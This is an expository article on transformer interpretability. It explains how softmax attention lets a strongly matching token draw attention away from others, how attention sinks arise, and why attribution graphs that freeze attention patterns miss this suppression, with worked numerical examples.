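# Suppression by attention redistribution in transformers, and how to detect it

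## Attention heads, scores and attributions

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Its attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. At each position, a head divides a fixed total of attention among the tokens up to that point. Suppression by attention redistribution occurs when one token matches so well that the head attends to it instead of another, and most of what the other token would have contributed is never copied. The favoured token does not cancel the other's contribution by writing anything negative, so what the head copied shows only a large contribution from one token and a small one from the other. To see that the first caused the second to be small, one has to look at how the head divided its attention.

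### The residual stream

A language model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. A stack of layers then refines the vector. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes the vectors at one token position across the layers as the model's "running state for that token". Researchers call this state the residual stream.

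The residual stream is a running sum. Each layer reads from it and adds its output back, so at any depth the stream equals the token's original vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. A typical layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and add their outputs independently, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each position separately. Only the heads move information between positions. After the last layer, a step called unembedding turns the stream into one number for each word in the vocabulary, called the word's logit. A higher logit means the model assigns a higher probability to that word coming next.

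The residual stream is a sum, so information stays in it until a later component writes its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that certain heads and MLP neurons clear information this way. An analyst can find the negative term this leaves, but attention redistribution leaves no such term. The suppressed information stays intact in its own token's stream, and very little of it reaches the position where the model needs it.

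### One head, step by step

The natural continuation of the prompt *Aunt Sally met Uncle Bob. Later, Aunt* is *Sally*, and a head that helps to produce it must favour *Sally* over *Bob*. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied a longer prompt of this type in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, where Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a second "Aunt" with the "Sally" that followed the first.

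The position a head writes to is the destination, here the final *Aunt*. A position it reads from is a source. A rule called causal masking restricts the sources to the destination itself and the tokens before it. Write $x_d$ for the residual stream at the destination and $x_s$ for the stream at a source. The head multiplies these vectors by three learned matrices to form a query, a key and a value:

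$$q_d = W_Q x_d, \qquad k_s = W_K x_s, \qquad v_s = W_V x_s.$$

The query and keys determine where the head attends, and the values contain the information it can copy. These vectors are short compared with the residual stream, often 64 or 128 numbers long, so a head reads only a small part of the information in the stream.

The attention score of a source is the dot product of the destination's query with the source's key. Substituting the definitions gives

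$$S_{ds} = q_d^\top k_s = x_d^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_s = x_d^\top W_{QK}\, x_s, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K.$$

The score is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in the source's stream when the destination's is held fixed, and vice versa. So if either stream is a sum of parts, we can expand the score into a sum term by term.

For the example, we can use a head whose queries and keys have two entries. The first entry concerns whether a person's name fits, and the second whether the word comes after "Aunt". The final *Aunt* has the query $(1, 1)$. *Sally* is a name and follows "Aunt", so its key is $(1, 1)$. *Bob* is a name but follows "Uncle", so its key is $(1, 0)$. A third source is the marker that many models place at the start of every text, with the key $(0, 0)$. We leave out the other words to keep the arithmetic short. The scores are then 2 for *Sally*, 1 for *Bob* and 0 for the marker.

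*Sally*'s key can reflect the preceding word only if something, such as an earlier head, has carried that information to *Sally*'s position. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Kamath and colleagues found many links from the first "Aunt" to the "Sally" next to it. Most of these links turned "this is Aunt" into "the last token was Aunt", and nearly all the strong ones ran through the same small group of heads. A score in a late layer may thus depend on information that several earlier heads have moved.

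The matrix $W_{QK}$ can encode almost any relation between tokens, including dissimilarity, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that two tokens are alike. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined a head in the same Claude model that, from "Madrid", attends to Messi rather than to Modrić, although Modrić is the one who played for Real Madrid. They generated 185 sentences that list five cities as all belonging to one country when one of the five does not. In 98% of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. This happens because a country's query tends to point away from the keys of its own cities. After subtracting averages, Luger and colleagues measured a mean cosine similarity (a measure of alignment that runs from −1 to 1) of −0.47 between the two, and of about zero for cities elsewhere. In the residual stream, before the head's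 matrices act, a country and its own cities are mildly aligned, at +0.17, so the head turns a resemblance into a low score. This is only part of the head's behaviour, as many of the ordinary texts on which it is active don't fit the pattern cleanly.

Scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function converts them into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one at each destination:

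$$A_{ds} = \frac{e^{S_{ds}}}{\sum_{s'} e^{S_{ds'}}}.$$

The denominator sums over every source the destination can attend to, so changing one score changes all of that destination's weights. A head's attention pattern is the full set of weights it produces on a prompt, with one row for each destination.

Finally the head averages the values, using the weights, and multiplies the result by an output matrix $W_O$ before adding it to the destination's stream:

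$$h_d = W_O \sum_s A_{ds}\, v_s.$$

In the example, let the head copy names. With all its attention on *Sally* it would raise the logit of "Sally" by 4, with all its attention on *Bob* it would raise the logit of "Bob" by 4, and the marker's value is zero. Softmax and the weighted sum then give these figures:

| Source | Key | Score | Attention weight | What the head adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sally* | (1, 1) | 2 | 0.665 | 2.66 to the logit of "Sally" |
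| *Bob* | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.245 | 0.98 to the logit of "Bob" |
| Start marker | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.090 | nothing |

The head favours "Sally" by 1.68 logits, and every number it has written is positive or zero.

Real heads involve some extra steps. Most models divide the score by the square root of the query's dimension, a constant that one can absorb into $W_{QK}$. They also normalise the stream before each head reads it, which rescales the vectors by an amount that differs from token to token. Many also use rotary position embeddings, which alter the query and key transformations according to each token's position, so the score depends on the tokens' positions as well as the two streams. Kamath and colleagues note this last complication but expect their method of splitting up scores to extend to all the common designs.

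### The QK side and the OV side

The equations above fall into two halves. Queries and keys enter only through $W_{QK}$, and values reach the output only through the product $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, so the whole head comes down to

$$h_d = \sum_s A_{ds}\, W_{OV}\, x_s.$$

The QK side determines where the head attends, and the OV side determines what it copies from there and in what form it writes the result. Once a source's attention weight is set, its effect doesn't depend on anything else about the destination. Elhage and colleagues found that this causes an error in small models. A head can attend from "in" back to "keep" and raise the probability of "mind", as in *keep in mind*. The same head can attend from "at" back to "keep" and raise the probability of "bay", as in *keep at bay*. Because the OV side receives only "keep" in both cases, the head also raises the probability of *keep in bay*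 and *keep at mind*.

In a large model, the QK and OV sides of a head can differ a good deal in sophistication. Luger and colleagues describe a head that is active on rhyming verse. From the end of "gleam", it attends to the line break that came after "dream". The QK side matches an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a line break after an "ee" sound, while the OV side only copies the line break. A record of what this head copied would make it look trivial, because its sophistication is in where it attends.

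Where a head attends and what it moves can be separated algebraically, but training may still couple them. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues compared components that jointly learn what to move and which heads should move it with components that learn only what is present at a token. The joint components were somewhat easier to interpret and, over most of the range tested, reconstructed the layer as well or substantially better. The researchers concluded that the two are probably coupled in real models, but asked readers to treat the work as preliminary, like results shared at a lab meeting. Such coupling wouldn't change the arithmetic of suppression, but a study of only where a head attends, or only what it moves, might capture just part of a learned behaviour.

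### Features

A single number in the residual stream usually means nothing on its own, and individual neurons in an MLP often respond to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore describe the model's internal state in terms of features, which are directions in that state. Each feature is active on few inputs and often has a readable meaning. Examples in *Sparse Transformer* (2026) include "past tense", "character names" and "sentiment".

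Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network whose encoder converts the model's vector into a much longer list of feature activations, nearly all of them zero, and whose decoder rebuilds the vector from the rest. A transcoder has the same design but predicts an MLP's output from its input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used transcoders as interpretable substitutes for MLPs when tracing a computation. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained one on a 36-layer model with 32,768 features per layer, with only 360 features active on any one token across all layers. It left about 27% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained.

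Features are an approximation, and partly a product of the tool used to find them. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 public transcoders and found that roughly half of the active features in late layers were near copies of single MLP neurons. The remaining features varied more between training runs. A label such as "name of an aunt" is best treated as a hypothesis about what a direction represents, and two teams who train transcoders on the same model may find different features.

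### Attribution

Attribution means splitting an output into contributions from its causes. Where the output is a plain sum the job is easy, because each term is a contribution and the terms add up to the total. The attribution graphs of Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, apply this idea to features. Each node is mostly an active feature or an input token, and an edge from one feature to another has the value

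$$\text{contribution} = \text{activation of the earlier feature} \times \text{weight of the connection}.$$

The edges into a feature add up to its total input. If two earlier features have activations 3 and 1 and connection weights 0.5 and −1, their contributions are 1.5 and −1, and the later feature receives 0.5. A researcher can trace an output to the input words that contributed to it by following large edges backwards. The model completes the prompt *The National Digital Analytics Group (N* with *DAG*, and the graph for this prompt has separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", each leading to features for the word's first letter.

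However, transformers contain nonlinear operations such as softmax, and Ameisen and colleagues get a plain sum by treating the attention weights as constants. They also replace the MLPs with transcoders, so a graph describes a substitute for the model. To test how well a graph describes the original model, they switched features off one at a time and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graph had assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is high enough to make a graph a useful source of hypotheses but too low to trust any single edge without checking it.

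### Activation patching

Activation patching tests a hypothesis by copying an internal value from one run of the model into another and measuring how the output changes. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the first prompt and saves the model's internal values, then runs the second and replaces the vector at one chosen layer and position with the saved one. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that vector was enough to carry the difference between the two landmarks. If nothing changes, the information the model relied on was somewhere else.

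The choice of prompts fixes the question. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, contrast the technique with ablation, which sets a value to zero and so disturbs everything the value was good for. A patch between two prompts about different landmarks leaves alone whatever they share, such as the language of the sentence or the fact that the answer is a place. The price is that patching cannot detect the components that handle the shared part, however important they are. (In their paper "source" and "destination" refer to the two runs, and they warn that the words have nothing to do with sources and destinations in attention.)

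Copying a value from a run that shows the behaviour into one that doesn't tests whether the value is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda show with a small example that the two tests can give different results. If a behaviour requires both component A and component B, restoring A alone doesn't bring it back, because B is still wrong, but damaging either one destroys it. If A and B are substitutes, restoring either one brings the behaviour back, and damaging only one leaves it intact.

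For the running example, a suitable second prompt is *Aunt Sally met Uncle Bob. Later, Uncle*, where the correct next word is *Bob*. An experimenter could save the head's output at the final word of this prompt and insert it at the same position in the original run. A shift in the model's prediction from "Sally" towards "Bob" would show that the head's output carries the difference between the prompts. But that output depends on both attention weights and values. When two prompts also differ in their earlier words, patching the whole output cannot distinguish a head that attended to a different position from one that attended to the same position but read a different value there.

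## How a stronger match at one position takes attention from the others

A source can lose attention even when its own score stays the same, because the softmax denominator also includes every other source's score.

### Raising one score

Take one head at one destination, and write $S_T$ and $A_T$ for the score and weight of a source T. If $Z = \sum_s e^{S_s}$ is the softmax denominator, then $A_T = e^{S_T}/Z$. Suppose the score of a rival R rises by $\delta$ while every other score stays the same. Only R's term in the denominator changes, from $e^{S_R}$ to $e^{S_R}e^{\delta}$. Since $e^{S_R} = A_R Z$, the new denominator is

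$$Z' = Z + e^{S_R}(e^{\delta} - 1) = Z\left[1 + A_R(e^{\delta} - 1)\right].$$

T's numerator is still $e^{S_T}$, so its new weight is

$$A_T' = \frac{A_T}{1 + A_R(e^{\delta} - 1)}.$$

Every source other than R shrinks by this same factor. They keep their proportions to one another, and R gains exactly what they lose.

*Softplus Attention with Re-weighting Boosts Length Extrapolation in Large Language Models* (Gao, Spratling and Gionfrida, 2026) splits softmax into an exponential, which makes every score positive, and a division, which makes the results sum to one. The exponential acts on each source separately, so a rise in R's score reduces T's weight only at the division.

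The less attention R starts with, the more its score must rise to halve T's weight. The weight halves when $A_R(e^{\delta} - 1) = 1$, or $\delta = \ln(1 + 1/A_R)$. The required rise is 1.1 if R starts with half the attention, 2.5 if it starts with 0.09, and 6.9 if it starts with 0.001. The score of a source with almost no attention can therefore rise considerably before T's weight drops noticeably. If R starts at 0.001, a rise of 4 reduces T's weight by about 5%, and a rise of 9 reduces it by 89%.

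For small changes we can differentiate the formula at $\delta = 0$, which gives

$$\frac{\partial A_T}{\partial S_R} = -A_T A_R, \qquad \frac{\partial A_T}{\partial S_T} = A_T(1 - A_T).$$

The first slope is symmetric, so T loses weight to R at the same rate as R would lose it to T. It is steepest when both sources hold a lot of attention and almost flat when either holds very little. Because of the same coupling, a training update that strengthens one token's match also pushes the others down. Gao and colleagues compare this to lateral inhibition, in which active neurons damp the activity of their neighbours.

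### A worked example

Consider a head with three sources. T holds the information the model needs, R is a potential rival, and B is the first token of the text. T has a score of 3, R has 1, and B has 2. If T received all the head's attention, it would add 2 to the logit of the right answer. R and B add nothing to that logit, however much attention they receive. Now suppose a feature matching the destination's query becomes active at R, raising R's score to 5.

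| Source | Score before | Weight before | Score after | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 3 | 0.665 | 3 | 0.114 |
| R | 1 | 0.090 | 5 | 0.844 |
| B | 2 | 0.245 | 2 | 0.042 |

The formula gives the same result. With $\delta = 4$, its denominator is $1 + 0.09003 \times 53.6 = 5.83$, and the weights of T and B both shrink by that factor. The head's contribution to the right answer falls by 1.10 logits, from $0.665 \times 2 = 1.33$ to $0.114 \times 2 = 0.23$, even though R writes nothing and T's score and value are unchanged. T's weight initially fell by only 0.06 per point of R's score, less than half its average rate of loss over the whole rise, so a gradient can be a poor estimate of the effect of a large change.

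The effect on the head's output also depends on what R writes. Let $h$ be the head's contribution before the change and $w_R$ what R would contribute with all the attention. Then

$$h' = \lambda h + (1 - \lambda)\, w_R, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{1 + A_R(e^{\delta} - 1)}.$$

So a rise in R's score pulls the output towards R's contribution. In the example, $\lambda$ is 0.17 and $w_R$ is 0, so the head's total contribution falls to 17% of its original 1.33. If R had also written +2, the total would have risen from 1.51 to 1.92, even though T would have lost just as much weight. T's loss of weight hurts the answer only when the position that gains the weight contributes less to it than T did.

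Many weak matches can also take attention from a token, as one strong match does. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that adding a source can never raise the weight of an existing one, because each new source adds a positive term to the denominator. If we add a hundred tokens with a score of zero to the original example, T's weight falls from 0.665 to 0.154, though each new token receives less than 1% of the attention. Gao and colleagues describe this flattening as a general problem in long texts, where attention loses its distinct peaks. In such cases, there may be no single token that accounts for the lost attention.

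### Only differences between scores matter

Dividing one weight by another cancels the denominator, and taking logarithms leaves

$$\ln\frac{A_T}{A_R} = S_T - S_R.$$

The log-odds between two sources equal the difference between their scores, regardless of the other sources' scores. At first, T's score is 2 points higher than R's, so T gets $e^2 = 7.39$ times R's weight. After the change, R's score is 2 points higher than T's, so R gets 7.39 times T's weight. T's score stays 1 point above B's, so T keeps 2.72 times B's weight even though both lose most of their attention.

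Adding a constant $c$ to every score leaves the weights unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by $e^c$. The scores 3, 2 and 1 for T, B and R give the same three weights as the scores 2, 1 and 0 did for *Sally*, *Bob* and the start marker. We therefore can't tell how much weight a score of 3 gives a position without knowing the other scores.

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) computed the scores that pairs of features would produce in the heads of the next layer. The totals were strongly positive in the middle layers of Gemma-2-9B and negative in almost every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Liu and Deng point out that softmax ignores the overall level of the scores, so this difference in sign may not reflect a fundamental difference between the models. In absolute size, the scores of both models peak in the middle layers.

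In *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention*, Lee (2026) removes the arbitrary level by subtracting the average score at each destination. The centred scores then sum to zero, and Lee describes attention as a zero-sum competition among the visible positions. In the example, the centred scores for T, R and B change from 1, −1 and 0 to −0.33, 1.67 and −1.33. T's centred score falls even though its original score is still 3.

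The logarithm of an attention weight is the score minus a constant that all sources at the destination share, so the weights are enough to recover the centred scores but not the original ones. Attention patterns therefore show how the scores changed relative to one another, but not which scores changed.

### Three routes to a lower weight

T can lose weight because of a change at the rival, at the destination, or at T itself. To compare these cases, we can give the example's head two-dimensional queries and keys. The query is (1, 0), and the keys of T, R and B are (3, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 0), which produces the original scores of 3, 1 and 2.

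Three different changes can leave T with the same weight if we choose the numbers to make it so. R's key may gain a match and become (5, 3). The query may change to (0, 1), so that the head scores the keys on something else and ranks the sources differently. Or T's key may lose its match and fall to (0.26, 1).

| What changes | Scores of T, R, B | Weights of T, R, B | Head's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
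| Nothing | 3, 1, 2 | 0.665, 0.090, 0.245 | 1.33 |
| R's key gains a match | 3, 5, 2 | 0.114, 0.844, 0.042 | 0.23 |
| The query changes | 1, 3, 0 | 0.114, 0.844, 0.042 | 0.23 |
| T's key loses its match | 0.26, 1, 2 | 0.114, 0.238, 0.648 | 0.23 |

Only the stronger key at R leaves T's score unchanged, with one exception. A new query could also leave it unchanged if the query moved in a direction orthogonal to T's key, but then T would lose weight only if other scores changed. When a source has lost attention, the first check is therefore whether its own score fell. If it didn't, the cause must be another term in the softmax denominator.

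You can't tell from the attention pattern alone whether the key at R got stronger or the query changed. Both give identical weights in the table, because the scores 3, 5, 2 and 1, 3, 0 differ by a constant. With a stronger key, something in the text at R's position drew the attention away. With a changed query, the difference arose at the destination, and R may be unchanged.

A source's gain in attention also doesn't show that it caused another source's loss. When T's key loses its match, R's weight rises from 0.090 to 0.238 and B's from 0.245 to 0.648, though neither source has changed. They split the weight T lost in proportion to the weights they already had. An observer who saw only B's weight rise and T's fall could easily conclude, wrongly, that B took the attention.

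A query can also change in length without changing direction. Doubling the original query doubles the scores to 6, 2 and 4, and T's weight rises from 0.665 to 0.867. The sources stay in the same order, but the gaps between their scores widen, which gives more weight to the source with the highest score. If R already had the highest score, the same doubling would take weight from T.

A single active feature can cause all this in real models. Liu and Deng multiply a feature's direction by the query and key matrices of the next layer's heads. The query product gives the feature's effect on what its position attends to, and the key product gives its effect on how strongly later positions attend to that position.

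Liu and Deng then tested the prediction by removing features while the model ran. Using only the weights, they picked query features predicted to concentrate a head's attention on a few targets, and key features predicted to attract a lot of attention. For comparison, they also removed a feature of similar size that was active at the same place in the same prompt. Removing the query features disturbed the chosen head's attention 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing the comparison feature (the range of medians across tests). For the key features, the ratio was 9 to 37. These ratios don't describe a typical feature, because Liu and Deng selected features with strong predicted effects and used the prompts that activated each one most. The results show that one feature can shift attention substantially through either the query or the key.

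Removing a key feature at R lowers R's score, which raises the attention weight of every other source. The feature therefore supports attention to R and suppresses attention to the other sources.

### The attention sink as a standing rival

A token can draw attention away from the others even if it has nothing to do with what the text is about. In most language models, many heads give a large share of their attention to the first token, whatever it is. A token that collects attention this way is called an attention sink. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports that, on texts of 64 tokens, the first token received more than 0.3 of the attention on average in 77% of heads in GPT2-XL and 99% in LLaMA3-8B. When random tokens replaced the texts, these figures fell only to 70% and 91%, so the sinks can't depend much on meaning.

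The first token receives more attention than the others because of the direction of its key. Gu and colleagues found that in LLaMA3-8B this key is much shorter than other tokens' keys but lies at a small angle to most queries, which is enough to produce a high score. In one head of a smaller Llama model, Lee measured an average centred score of 6.1 for the first token, against about 1.5 for a token attending to itself. A gap of that size corresponds to roughly a hundredfold difference in weight.

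The value at the first token is usually small as well, so a head that attends to it writes very little. In the running example, B is the sink. If its score were 6 instead of 2, it would take 0.947 of the attention and leave T with 0.047, and the head would add only 0.09 to the right answer. T's score would also have to reach 6 for T to receive about half the attention. A source therefore has to score about as high as the sink before the head writes much.

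In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) call a head active on a token when it contributes a lot to that token and dormant when it contributes almost nothing. They found a head in Llama 2-7B that is active on computer code from GitHub and dormant on Wikipedia articles, where its attention goes almost entirely to the first token. Ran-Milo cites a similar head that Barbero and colleagues described in Gemma 7B, which responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start marker.

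Because of causal masking, the first token can attend only to itself, so when it acts as a sink, its key is the same in every prompt that begins with that token. Features elsewhere in the prompt can't strengthen this key, as they can an ordinary rival's. If the sink gains weight at a given position, either the query there is different or some other source's score has fallen.

Training could produce this arrangement because a head's attention weights always sum to one, so the head has no direct way of attending to nothing. It can't fully ignore a token either. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) notes that softmax gives a source a weight of exactly zero only if another score is infinitely higher. A head with nothing useful to copy still has to put its attention somewhere, and a token with a negligible value does the least damage.

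Guo and colleagues used a small transformer and an artificial task to work out how this could develop. After any of three trigger characters, the model had to copy the character before the trigger. After any other character, it had to predict the next one from learned frequencies. The MLP learned the frequencies and the attention head learned to copy. On characters that weren't triggers, copying could only make the prediction worse, so training moved the head's attention to the start marker. Attention on the marker pushed the marker's value towards zero, which made it a better place for unneeded attention. The two trends kept reinforcing each other long after the model had learned the task.

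Gu and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the small value matters. They trained models of about 60 million parameters in which each head had an extra learned key attached to a value of zero. The extra key became the sink in 73% of heads and the first token in none, and the model's prediction error was practically unchanged. They then trained models in which the extra key had a fixed nonzero value, larger in each successive model. In one version of the experiment, at the largest value, only 1.5% of heads used the extra key as a sink, and 26% used the first token. So the sink moves when attention to its position adds too much to the head's output.

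*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes a second view of sinks, in which the model uses them to store information for later retrieval as well as to discard attention. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) concludes that the mechanism that creates sinks must differ between architectures.

### What happens without normalisation

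If heads need sinks because their weights must sum to one, a head without that constraint should be able to do the same work without a sink. In March 2026 Ran-Milo proved a version of this claim. In his task, each sequence begins with a start marker, followed by tokens with random content, one of which is the trigger. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all the tokens so far, excluding the marker. At every other position it must output zero.

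For a single layer of softmax attention, Ran-Milo shows that the smaller the model's worst error, the closer the weight on the start marker must come to one at every position except the trigger. (The result allows for exceptions on an arbitrarily small fraction of sequences.) The argument is by contradiction:

1. At the first position the head can attend only to the marker, and the correct output is zero, so the marker's value must be close to zero.
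2. Now take a sequence of just the marker and one ordinary token. The output at that token must also be zero, so the token's weight multiplied by its value must be close to zero. Adding more tokens can't raise the weight, so a similar bound holds in longer sequences.
3. If the head gave ordinary tokens a substantial share of its attention when there was no trigger, their values would therefore have to be close to zero.
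4. But at the trigger the head has to copy those values. Two sequences that differ in one ordinary token would produce nearly the same output there, although the correct averages are different.

The head needs informative values to copy when the trigger appears, and it can avoid copying them the rest of the time only by attending to the marker. With several layers, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position without a trigger, and it doesn't identify which layer.

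ReLU attention can solve the task without an attention sink. It sets negative scores to zero and divides the remaining scores by the number of sources other than the marker to get the weights. The divisor depends on the length of the text and not on the scores, so the weights don't have to add up to any particular total. In Ran-Milo's explicit solution, the trigger gives equal weight to the tokens to be averaged, and all other weights are zero, including every weight on the marker.

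He then trained both kinds of model on sequences of 16 tokens. Across 1,000 test sequences with the trigger in eighth place, the single-layer softmax model put nearly all its attention on the marker at every position except the trigger's, with hardly any variation. The ReLU model reached a similar accuracy with almost no attention on the marker. Two-layer and four-layer models showed the same contrast, although in the four-layer softmax model one head had no sink while others did. Guo and colleagues had seen ReLU have the same effect in their copying task in 2024.

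Under this scheme, R's higher score in the running example would raise R's weight from 0.5 to 2.5 but leave T's weight at $3/2 = 1.5$, so T would still add 3 logits. A change in the query or in T's own key could reduce T's weight, but a higher score at another position could not.

But ReLU both drops the normalisation and can give a source a weight of exactly zero, so comparing it with softmax doesn't show which difference removes the sink. Ran-Milo's proof extends to any attention in which the weights add up to at least some fixed positive amount and a new source never raises the weight of an old one, so the exponential isn't essential. Gu and colleagues separated the two differences by training small language models on ordinary text with the sigmoid function, which turns any score into a number between 0 and 1 but never exactly zero. They trained the models both with and without dividing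 the sigmoid outputs by their sum.

| Attention function | Weights sum to one | Heads with a sink | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Yes | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid | Yes | 30.24% | 3.74 |
| Sigmoid | No | 0.44% | 3.70 |

The two sigmoid models differ only in whether they normalise attention, and sinks appear only in the normalised one. The researchers rescaled the unnormalised model's attention weights after training so that they could count sinks in the same way. In models with a billion parameters, 45.11% of heads had a sink with softmax attention, compared with 2.46% with unnormalised sigmoid attention. These experiments are the best evidence that normalisation itself is responsible for sinks, because they use real text and change one thing at a time.

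Normalisation may not fully explain sinks. Gu and colleagues claim only that sinks stem from it at least partly. Ran-Milo's theorem covers tasks that call for a strict zero output, and he leaves open which other tasks require a sink. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) starts from a different cause, a mismatch in variance when heads average their values, which leads to extreme activations at the first token and then to the sink. It lists the sum-to-one rule as one reason for the mismatch, but proposes keeping softmax and normalising each head's output. Ran-Milo would expect such remedies to have limited success wherever a head needs to switch off, because the model may build another sink elsewhere.

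A stronger rival reduces T's weight through the division that makes the attention weights sum to one, whatever the reason for sinks. Models keep this division because it is useful. Gao and colleagues found that, in a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, many attention functions performed about equally well at the training length, but one unnormalised sigmoid design did far worse on texts eight times longer. Other designs add a gate after the attention step, which lets a head write nothing without needing a sink. Because the gate acts on the head's finished output, the weights inside the head still sum to one, and tokens can still take attention from one another in a model without sinks.

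## What an attribution with fixed attention patterns reports and what it omits

In the worked example, a feature at R lowered the right answer's logit by 1.10 without writing anything. An attribution graph of that run has no edge from R to the answer because of how researchers make its contributions add up.

### Why researchers freeze the pattern

Three parts of a transformer prevent its output from being a sum of contributions: the MLPs, the softmax in each attention head, and the normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a number that depends on the whole vector. Ameisen and colleagues replace the MLPs with transcoders. They also run the model once on the prompt, record the attention weights and the normalisation denominators, and treat these as constants. Any attribution that treats the attention weights this way is a frozen-pattern attribution.

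After these changes, the only nonlinear step left is the threshold a feature's input must pass for the feature to become active. Transcoders don't reproduce the MLPs perfectly, so Ameisen and colleagues add the missing part back at each token and layer as an "error node". The corrected substitute gives exactly the same activations and outputs as the original model on that prompt. They compare this substitute to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and can diverge from it elsewhere.

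In 2021, Elhage and colleagues proposed studying attention in two steps, first asking what a model does given its attention patterns and then why it has those patterns. Ge, Zhu and colleagues followed this plan to build graphs for GPT-2 Small in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024). They proved that an output's value equals the sum of the attributions of the graph's starting points, which are the word and position embeddings and the error terms. A researcher can therefore prune a graph and calculate how much of the output the remaining graph accounts for, without running the model again.

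Freezing the attention patterns also saves a lot of computation. The alternative, switching off each active feature in turn, takes one run of the model per feature. With everything nonlinear held constant, a single backward pass from a feature gives the exact direct effect of every earlier node on it (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025, *circuit-tracer*). The open-source library of the same name builds attribution graphs for models with up to 14 billion parameters.

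### What an edge contains

Take a feature $f$ at a source $s$, with activation $a_f$, that writes in the direction $u_f$. A later feature $g$ at the destination $d$ reads the stream along the direction $r_g$. If a single head connects them, the edge is

$$E_{f \to g} = a_f \, A_{ds} \, r_g^\top W_{OV}\, u_f.$$

In a deep model there are many routes from $f$ to $g$, through different heads and through chains of heads. The full edge is a sum over all these paths:

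$$E_{f \to g} = a_f \sum_{p} r_g^\top \, \pi_p \, u_f.$$

Here $\pi_p$ is the product of the steps along path $p$. A step along the residual stream leaves the vector unchanged, and a step through a head multiplies it by $A_{ds} W_{OV}$ for that head. This omits the constant factors from normalisation. A cross-layer transcoder feature writes at several layers, so its edge sums the paths from all of them. The edges into $g$ sum to the input to $g$.

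The attention weight enters the formula as a plain number. Its size depends on competition among all the sources at the destination, but $W_{QK}$ doesn't appear in the formula, so no feature gets an edge for raising or lowering a weight. Ameisen and colleagues say that their graphs account for the information that moves between positions, but not for why the model moved it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which later used the method, describes its direct effects as exact but adds that they don't include features' effects on attention patterns. Hanna and colleagues warn that circuits of this type often miss features relevant to attention.

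Freezing the normalisation denominators hides another kind of suppression by division. In many models the norm of the residual stream grows steadily from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues cite a conjecture that this growth helps make room for new information, because a layer can write at a larger magnitude, which raises the denominator and shrinks everything written earlier. A graph with constant denominators has no edge to represent this effect of the new information.

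### The value part and the pattern part

To see exactly what freezing omits, compare two runs on the same prompt. Let $A_s$ be the weights in the run that the graph describes, and $v_s$ what each source would contribute with all the head's attention. Let $A'_s$ and $v'_s$ be the same quantities after an experimenter removes one feature. (In the previous section the primes marked the run with the stronger match at R. Here they mark the run without it.) Adding and subtracting $\sum_s A_s v'_s$ splits the change in the head's output into two parts:

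$$h' - h = \underbrace{\sum_s A_s (v'_s - v_s)}_{\text{value part}} \; + \; \underbrace{\sum_s (A'_s - A_s)\, v'_s}_{\text{pattern part}}.$$

The equation is exact for changes of any size. The value part is the effect of changing the sources' values while keeping the attention pattern fixed. The pattern part is the effect of redistributing attention among the sources. Freezing the pattern sets $A'_s$ equal to $A_s$, which makes the pattern part zero, so frozen-pattern attribution contains only the value part.

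The split could also use $A'_s$ in the first sum and $v_s$ in the second. The two versions differ by $\sum_s (A'_s - A_s)(v'_s - v_s)$, an interaction that arises when a source's weight and value both change. Zou, Sun and colleagues used a split of this kind to study heads in three models in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026). They added a vector to the model's hidden state at one of ten token positions and asked the model which position they had altered. They multiplied the changes in the values by the attention weights of the altered run, which puts the interaction in the value part. A large value part can therefore include some of the effect of redistribution, and two studies that assign the interaction differently can report different shares for the same head.

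### The graph of the worked example

In the run with the strong match at R, the weights of T, R and B are 0.114, 0.844 and 0.042. T would add 2 logits to the right answer if it received all the attention, while R and B would add nothing. The graph therefore has an edge of 0.23 from T to the answer and no edge from R or B. This edge equals the head's entire contribution to the answer, so there is no unexplained remainder to suggest that anything is missing.

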